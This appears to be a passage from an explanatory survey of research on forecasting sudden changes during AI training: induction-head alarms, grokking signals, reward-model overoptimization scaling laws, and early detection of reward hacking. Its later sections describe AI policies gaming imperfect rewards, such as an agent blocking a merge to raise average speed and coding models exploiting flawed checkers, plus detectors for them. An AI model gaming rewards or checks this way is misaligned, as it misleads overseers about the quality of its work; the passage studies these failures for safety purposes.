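Researchers know of such a sequence for induction, the ability Howe tracked. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again, a network with induction will predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data.

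The network does this with two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Ms". When the network reaches the second "Ms", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Okafor", whose record matches, and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The induction head depends on these records, so the previous-token head has to form first.

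Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they recorded how much attention a head gave to the token that had followed it in the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention on that token scores 1.

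They found that they could predict when induction heads form from two settings, the number of text passages in each training step (the batch size, B) and the length of each passage in tokens (the context size, C):

steps until formation ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Induction heads should form after about 2,800 steps when each batch contains 16 passages of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the number of steps by about 23 percent. The number of parameters, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference.

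The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed results, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues calculated the correlation after converting steps into tokens, which multiplies the predicted and observed values by the same number, B × C. Since B × C varied enormously between models, even a mediocre formula would have given a high correlation. The formula is still useful because it gives a forecast before training starts, and runs with three seeds gave similar times, though the formula can't predict the differences between them.

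### A separate forecast for each run

In a 2026 preprint, Howe tried to predict the differences between seeds, using 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language in which passages repeated at varying distances. Howe counted induction as present once a network's advantage on repeated tokens reached 2 nats (about seven times as much probability on the correct token) at two measurements in a row.

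The internal signal that gave a median warning of 975 steps was the score of a previous-token head in the first layer, and the alarm fired when this score reached 0.10. The loss rule, which ranked the runs equally well, gave only 50 steps of warning, even though Howe chose the best threshold for it in hindsight. The networks' copying also improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump.

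The timing of the jump did not vary much between seeds, so a prediction of step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm allowed a much narrower forecast. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the jump in all 15 other runs.

Howe then fixed the rules and recorded them publicly before training new networks under different conditions:

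| Change in the new runs | Forecast | Jumps within the forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test used a new rule because the old one had failed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the jump became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. The ratio of the alarm's step to the jump's step was more stable. Its median was 0.84 across 80 runs under various conditions, so multiplying the alarm's step by 1.19 gives a good estimate of when induction will appear.

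This makes the third test easier to pass than the first two. For an alarm at step 5,500, the new rule predicts a jump between steps 6,105 and 7,480, an interval nearly as wide as the whole spread of the original 30 runs. The underlying estimate of 1.19 was much more accurate than that width suggests, falling within about 3 percent of the actual ratio in all five runs. But with only five runs, a rule whose interval is right just 70 percent of the time would still pass about one time in six.

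Nobody knows why the ratio is near 84 percent or whether it applies to other abilities. If it did, a training run that gained an ability on day 60 would set off the alarm around day 51.

### Testing for false alarms

In the original language, Howe also trained 15 networks that could never acquire induction. Ten learned from data without repeated passages, where induction would not have helped. The other five had only one layer, so the two heads could not work in sequence. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

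Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but the highest scores in those ten networks were only 0.036 to 0.061, well short of the threshold. In this language, knowing the previous token helped only when passages repeated. The test therefore didn't show what would happen if the head formed for a reason other than repetition.

Howe tested this with the second language, in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even without induction. The alarm fired falsely in all ten networks that could not acquire induction, between steps 650 and 4,400.

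Howe had planned beforehand to require early signs of copying as well, and this removed the false alarms in these blocked runs. In the ten runs that could acquire induction, the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked the runs perfectly. Each signal covers a weakness in the other, since the head may be serving another purpose and the copying signal alone briefly misfired in two of the runs that later acquired induction.

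Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate signal in any of the 33 blocked runs, but an actual false-alarm rate of 9 percent would still produce none about one time in twenty. The repair also depended on knowing in advance how the head could make the alarm unreliable. A component of a large language model may have many uses, and the model's developers may not know most of them.

### When the training recipe changes

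Howe's less successful experiments used 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. In some runs, Howe intervened in training in ways that changed the time to generalization by up to a factor of 100.

On digit recognition, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs, 60 percent of the wait for the jump, and raised no false alarms in runs where the jump was blocked. It failed in runs where Howe controlled the total size of the weights, which disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. An alarm based on weight size alone also failed, with a median warning of zero. A simpler measurement of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was prone to false alarms on other data.

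This is a practical problem because developers often change how they train models. If they adjust an alarm until it stops misfiring on old runs, they may also make it miss the event in the next run. Howe partly solved the problem by using existing knowledge of which weight sizes allow a network to generalize. Adding this weight-size condition to the simpler measurement gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same intervention, with no missed events.

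Other attempts failed. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digit recognition, and vice versa. On arithmetic, no method kept false alarms at or below 5 percent. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms on new runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the interventions.

The successes are more credible because Howe also published these failures. But the work is a single-author preprint on very small networks, and the only record that Howe fixed the rules in advance is the project's own public repository. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

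### Rival early-warning signals

An older method is meant to predict whether a network will grok at all. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that training loss tends to oscillate early on in networks that grok. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. They compared that strength with accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps, across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

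The two maps looked similar, so the early oscillations might help a researcher decide which settings to train for longer. In one example, the network generalized at around step 7,000, more than 6,000 steps after the measurement. But Notsawo and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and gave no threshold for an alarm. High learning rates also strengthened oscillations without necessarily leading to generalization. Since they compared different settings, the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish between runs that differ only in their random seed. The method also doesn't predict when a network will grok, and a network that would have generalized at step 12,000 counts as a failure.

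*ILDR* predicts timing more directly. Its signal is the ratio of the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers to the spread among examples that share an answer. An alarm fires when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Across eight seeds of modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before generalization, and the rank correlation between the published alarm and generalization times is about 0.89. Another signal, based on slow changes in the gradient, came early for three seeds and late for the other five. All eight networks grokked, so these runs provide no information about false alarms.

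The commutator defect, the loss-landscape signal described earlier, seems much worse at predicting when grokking will occur if the learning rate is held constant. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, three runs on nested brackets at one learning rate all showed the warning at step 200, but they generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower rate, the run with the earliest warning generalized last. The signal came before grokking in these runs but gave little indication of how much later grokking would occur.

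Networks that never grok may also trigger the warning. In the same author's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in such networks, more than enough to meet the first condition, a tenfold rise. The second condition, a minimum absolute value, might prevent some of these false alarms.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) compares networks that grok with networks that don't. It reports that a measure calculated from cascades in their gradients separates the two groups roughly 100 to 200 epochs before the grokking networks generalize.

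*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* describes the tradeoff between early warnings and false alarms more fully. Its method tracks the probabilities that a network assigns to the correct answers for 100 training examples. It fits a simple linear model to how these probabilities change over each short window of training, and treats a much worse fit than usual as a sign of an approaching transition.

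At its main setting, the alarm gave a median warning of 1,068 steps in four of the five runs that grokked. It also fired in six of the twelve runs that did not grok, so six of its ten alarms were false. A more sensitive setting caught all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the twelve, while a stricter one caught two and gave three false alarms. On another set of seeds, the main setting caught none of the runs that grokked. The signal can rank runs fairly well, but users would not have known where to set the threshold.

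### From small networks to language models

Howe also found that the previous-token head comes first in five versions of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, which are language models that other groups had trained. After 1 billion training tokens, for instance, OLMo 2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy repeated sequences.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to test the timing. In all five Pythia models, induction appeared between the checkpoints at 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Howe adds that public collections contain only one run per configuration, but Baherwani and colleagues had ten seeds for each of their Pythia sizes. Researchers probably can't use those runs to time induction more precisely, but they could look in them for precursors of abilities that appear later and at more varied times.

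False alarms would be harder to study in large models. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing the training data that a particular ability depends on. A developer would have to pay for those extra runs and know which data to remove. The developer would also need a precursor to monitor, and Howe acknowledges that none is known for most worrying abilities.

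## Scaling laws for optimizing against an imperfect reward model

Howe's alarms depend on finding an internal component that forms before the ability does. Forecasting is easier to start when a change comes from optimizing a model against a reward, because forecasters can measure how far the optimization has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives formulas that use this measurement to forecast when further optimization will start to make a model's responses worse.

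### Reward models and Goodhart's law

Many developers train language models on human preferences, but this training requires far more judgments than people can supply. They therefore ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of responses, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model gives each response a score. If responses A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually

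P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95 percent.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts them to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being optimized the "policy".

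Both methods search for high scores, and a response can have a high score without being good. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a reward model has learned from its comparisons that longer answers tend to be better. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of four answers may get a slightly fuller one, but may get pages of padding when choosing from 10,000.

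### A gold model in place of people

Finding out when optimization starts to do harm requires judging responses at many levels of optimization, and paying people to do this is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and compared the proxy reward with the gold reward. They scaled the gold reward so that the original policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

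One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a muddled description of a tornado highest. The tornado response had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original:

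KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the optimized policy's probability of writing response y, π₀(y) is the original policy's, and the average is over the optimized policy's responses. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, these responses are typically about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as they were before optimization.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be a response's rank by proxy score among all the responses the original policy might write, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Without selection, every value of u is equally likely. A response at u wins only if the other n − 1 responses rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n − 1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winning responses. Their average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives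 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes the benefit of optimizing, and b describes the harm that gradually overtakes it.

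The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × exp(a/b − 1).

The following table shows best-of-n with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, and a proxy reward assumed to rise by 1.2 for each unit of d.

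| Responses sampled, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 responses per prompt. At 16 nats, the selected responses are no better on average than the first one the model writes. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise steadily from 0 to 4.8 and could not tell where the gold reward peaked. The formula is meant to predict that peak.

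Here, the underlying metric is d and the formula is the link function. The predicted change is a gradual turn instead of a jump, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. In the example, sampling anywhere from 6 to 22,000 responses gets at least three quarters of the best possible gain.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is harder to locate because its location depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, but if b is really 0.36, it is at 35 nats. The same 10 percent reduction in b moves the peak in the best-of-n example only from 4 to 4.9 nats. Even so, a developer who stopped at 20 nats instead of 35 would lose only about 3 percent of the maximum gain.

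### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. They then sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt, and the curve they had fitted to the earlier results correctly forecast the new ones.

The sixtyfold increase in n raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the forecast did not reach as far as the increase in n suggests. The researchers show the match in a plot but give no numerical error.

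Their evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it after trying several alternatives on their results, then checked whether a curve fitted to the early part of each run matched the later part. A version with log(1 + d) in place of log d extrapolated much worse. The chosen formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when the policy has barely moved.

A forecast in d is fairly easy to convert into training time. When the researchers trained without a penalty on divergence, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. If the predicted peak is at twice the current d, the developer has about as many steps left as the run has already taken. But the developer needs some gold scores from early in the run to estimate a and b.

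### Proxy size, data and policy size

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, both a and b varied roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every proxy, and only b varied. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Researchers can use these trends to estimate the peak for a proxy they have not yet optimized against. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trends.

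More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed less regular trends. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data did not.

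The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimization, although one might expect a more capable policy to find a proxy's flaws sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes and list a fuller study as future work.

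### Why more optimization can make responses worse

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the gold reward plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. If both follow bell curves, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

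for each point of proxy reward. With equal variances, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average only one point better. This makes the proxy too optimistic, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Noise of this kind can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues suggest that it explains why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the later decline, and therefore the constant b, to extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes the policy toward responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer predict quality. For example, length might indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among extremely long ones. This would explain why larger proxies, which may generalize better, have a smaller b.

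*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this explanation with a best-of-n experiment. With standard sampling, quality rose and then fell as n grew, as usual. When the researchers lowered the scores of responses unfamiliar to the reward model, quality kept improving with n.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, the proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

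In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of this, and they warn that the scaling laws may break down once models become capable of it, and that the change could be abrupt. There is no reason to expect values of a and b fitted before a policy starts manipulating the proxy to hold afterwards. Forecasting a sudden switch to reward hacking during training is therefore a separate problem from forecasting the gradual decline that these formulas describe.

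Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the gold reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always overestimates the gold reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never lowers the gold reward.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four ways the average true reward can change as n increases in best-of-n sampling. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a proof that this curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. That seems too general, because the curve can change direction twice if the true reward rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases. If the true reward only rises and then falls with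 the proxy score, the curve can change direction at most once, so a developer who had measured a clear decline would not need to look for a second peak. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the best n, but it needs true scores as well as proxy scores.

### Limits of the original experiment

Although developers can observe the proxy reward directly, Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for it. It looked almost linear in d, but a linear fit worked badly, and their fitted curves underestimated it at high divergence. They could therefore predict the gold reward more reliably than the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

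KL divergence also can't be used to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A developer who found that best-of-n peaked at 4 nats could not use that figure as a limit for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Part of the problem is that some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter the policy's behavior.

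Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with KL divergence. In Gao's experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Policies trained with the penalty ended at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence they had about the same gold reward as policies trained without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

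The most important limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human judgment, so it measures how the proxy departs from the gold model's labels but not how those labels depart from what people want. In the sponge riddle, the winning response out of 30,000 was a pothole that lets water through, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Human labels can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gold reward might therefore peak after the point at which people would have wanted the developer to stop optimizing.

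The curves describe averages over many prompts, so the formula can't predict when the response to a particular question will get worse. On the sponge riddle, for example, the gold score rose, fell below zero and rose again as n increased.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a constant sets how strongly it discourages the policy π from moving away from the original policy π₀. The policy is in effect its own reward model, with a score for each response y proportional to log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

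*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such policies also get worse with too much optimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, each with seven settings for the constant. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to judge how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

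Quality again tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence increased. When the researchers allowed a large divergence, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak in win rate but don't show which formula is right, which matters for predictions beyond the observed range. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted their curves to completed runs and did not forecast new ones.

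The usual training measurements gave little warning. For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was clearly related to the quality of its summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a policy that can give only three responses. The training data contain two comparisons of the first response with the second, and each wins once. DPO's loss is as low as possible when the policy gives each of these two responses half of the time, but it is equally low when the policy always gives the third response, which never appears in the data. Real preference data also cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, so a policy can shift probability to responses outside the data while the loss stays low.

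### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by treating optimization as choosing among random draws.

Suppose the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If m is large, the best of m responses is on average about σ√(2 log m) better than the mean. A dataset of M comparisons can include at most 2M responses. If only a fraction p of these is relevant to a particular prompt, the data provide information about roughly 2pM useful candidates. No policy can expect to do better than choosing the best of them. A separate argument shows that a policy with a divergence budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Combining the two limits gives

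gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When the budget K is small, it limits the gain. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the data limit the gain instead, and further optimization adds risk with no possible benefit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as much data would justify sampling about ten times as many responses.

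They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold gain each achieved by selecting from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this gain. A curve based on √M explained 80 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57 percent.

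This is good evidence that additional comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 25 percent. The exact formula is less certain, because a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0 percent. However, the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

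The rule has two important gaps for forecasting. It predicts how the budget should grow but not its size in nats, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The main experiments also tested the height of the peak but not its position, since the position was found for each proxy by checking gold scores. These experiments covered best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but included no policy training or human preferences.

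### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and both constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Each additional round adds less to the gold reward than the one before. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, a second round would add about 1.2 and a fourth about 0.5.

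*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and usually eight random seeds per method. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, though for most methods the improvements shrank after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

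These results match the general shape of Gao's prediction but don't test the formula itself. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all previous rounds, so the proxy kept improving, whereas a and b are fixed in the formula.

### Tests in recent training runs

More recent experiments raise doubts about using KL divergence as a general safety limit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The reported KL divergence was still below 0.01, so anyone who considered values below 0.01 safe would have missed the decline. If the reported figure is an average per token, as is common in training software, the total for a 300-token response could have been about 2 nats.

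Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested another possible predictor, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Their reward models were judges that pick the better of two stories. They used these judges to train policies to write stories, and evaluated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. A judge that agreed with the gold model on 79 percent of test pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82 percent. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. A judge's accuracy on stories written by people evidently wasn't enough to predict how it would perform on stories written by a policy trained with it.

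Policy size also mattered more than in Gao's experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, gold ratings peaked at around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and step 130 for an 8-billion one. This could mean that more capable policies exploit a judge's flaws sooner. But Gao compared peaks by KL divergence, not training steps, and the larger policy might have moved further from its starting point per step. In Rafailov's 2024 experiments, by contrast, the smallest models deteriorated first. But in those experiments a larger policy was also a larger reward model, and Gao's results suggest that a larger reward model should delay the decline.

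The gold ratings in the story experiment also warrant caution. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a policy at its peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare a sample of stories from the two types of judge, but the result was inconclusive.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and took the average of two gold models as the truth. They measured how much of the increase in proxy reward had no matching increase in gold reward:

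unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

After 600 steps, this share was between 41 and 66 percent, depending on the policy and proxy. But the gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing. Across the main runs, it fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which would be consistent with Gao's finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. Their direct evidence is weak. The gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations in a single run with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties, but 0.067 is within the range of the main runs.

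Behavior can also change greatly while an average stays stable. Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same Qwen policy against two proxies, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and the unsupported shares were almost identical, at 41 and 43 percent. They then tested the policies on ordinary factual questions and on questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The original policy left 10 percent of the factual questions unanswered and invented details about 83 percent of the nonexistent things. Training against the Qwen proxy raised the rate of invention to 97 percent and left the unanswered share at 10 percent. Training against the Llama proxy lowered the rate of invention to 17 percent, but the policy then left 67 percent of the factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. An accurate forecast of the average gold reward would not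 have been enough to predict either change.

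## Early signs of reward hacking and misalignment during training

Gao's formulas describe a gradual decline in gold reward, but reward hacking can also begin abruptly, when a model switches strategies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied such switches by giving agents deliberately flawed rewards and then making the agents more capable.

### Sharp drops in true reward

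Pan and colleagues used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID, and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each different from the "true reward" (their name for the gold reward). They trained agents on the proxies, mainly varying the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

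In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car joining a busy highway. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, while the proxy is higher when the average speed is higher. Suppose that 20 cars each have to travel 1,200 meters. If the agent's car merges, all 20 drive at 10 meters per second and take 120 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for 15 minutes, the other 19 can drive at 12 meters per second and finish in 100 seconds. The average speed during the wait rises to 11.4 meters per second, which increases the proxy reward, but the average journey then takes at least 140 seconds. In the simulation, smaller networks let the car merge and larger ones stopped it.

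Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as networks grew. Under four of these, it fell sharply at a particular network size, while the proxy reward rose. The fifth was the insulin task, where larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but increased costs.

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops, because both rewards can take many values. The agents' behavior had changed. In the COVID simulation, for example, larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before clear signs of infection. This worked well for public health and the economy but was politically damaging, which the proxy reward didn't measure. Pan and colleagues don't define how steep a drop must be to count as sharp, so the figure of four depends partly on judgment.

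The researchers measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes per agent. It was clearly positive on most tasks, even for agents that had learned to hack. It was lower after training than near the start, but still high, so a developer who checked whether the two rewards usually rose and fell together would have found nothing alarming.

The researchers also tested whether a detector could identify problematic policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behavior, and measured how differently the two acted in the same situations. One of the researchers had labeled 74 policies as acceptable or problematic. The main measure of success was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is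 50 percent for random guessing.

A detector based on the average difference in behavior scored 89 percent on a highway bottleneck but only 45 percent on COVID. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88 percent on COVID but 57 percent on one of the merging tasks. Every detector in the main comparison fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, and a developer would not know beforehand which one to trust. The detectors also evaluated finished policies, so even a perfect one would have recognized a change only after it had happened. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep AI systems safe.

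### Estimating exploits too rare to count

If a model hacks very rarely at first and then more often, a developer could in principle forecast the rise by tracking the rate while it is still tiny. But as with PassUntil, counting rare events takes a great many attempts. In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested a method that needs fewer attempts, using coding problems whose automatic checkers had deliberate flaws. It counted a solution as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a sound one.

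Importance sampling makes a rare event happen often, then corrects the estimated probability for the increase. Suppose a model begins its reasoning by looking for flaws in the checker once in 100,000 attempts, and produces an exploit in half of those cases. An exploit reached this way has a probability of 0.000005 per attempt, so a developer would need about 200,000 attempts to see one.

Now suppose a helper model writes the same opening once in ten attempts. The developer gives the helper's openings to the original model and lets it finish. In 1,000 attempts, about 100 begin by looking for flaws and about 50 of those end in an exploit. Because the helper writes this opening 10,000 times as often as the original model does, each exploit counts as only 0.0001 of an exploit. The total is 0.005, and dividing it by 1,000 attempts gives 0.000005, the correct rate. In general,

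estimated rate = average of E × p(opening) / q(opening),

where E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing the opening, and q is the helper's.

This gives the right answer on average, but a typical estimate can be far too low. Suppose the original model also produces exploits by accident, after an ordinary opening that it writes once in 1,000 attempts and follows with an exploit a fifth of the time. Accidental exploits are then 40 times as common as deliberate ones. If the helper writes the ordinary opening only once in a million attempts, the opening will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 attempts, and the estimate will stay near 0.000005. If it does appear and leads to an exploit, that exploit counts as 1,000 and pushes the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

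The helper therefore has to write openings that the original model might have written. EleutherAI trained a copy of the original model on exploiting solutions, then had the copy reason before answering. Because the training data contained no reasoning, the copy's reasoning still resembled the original's, but it led to exploits more often. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy produced exploits 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original model also assigned a much higher probability to the copy's openings than to Sonnet's.

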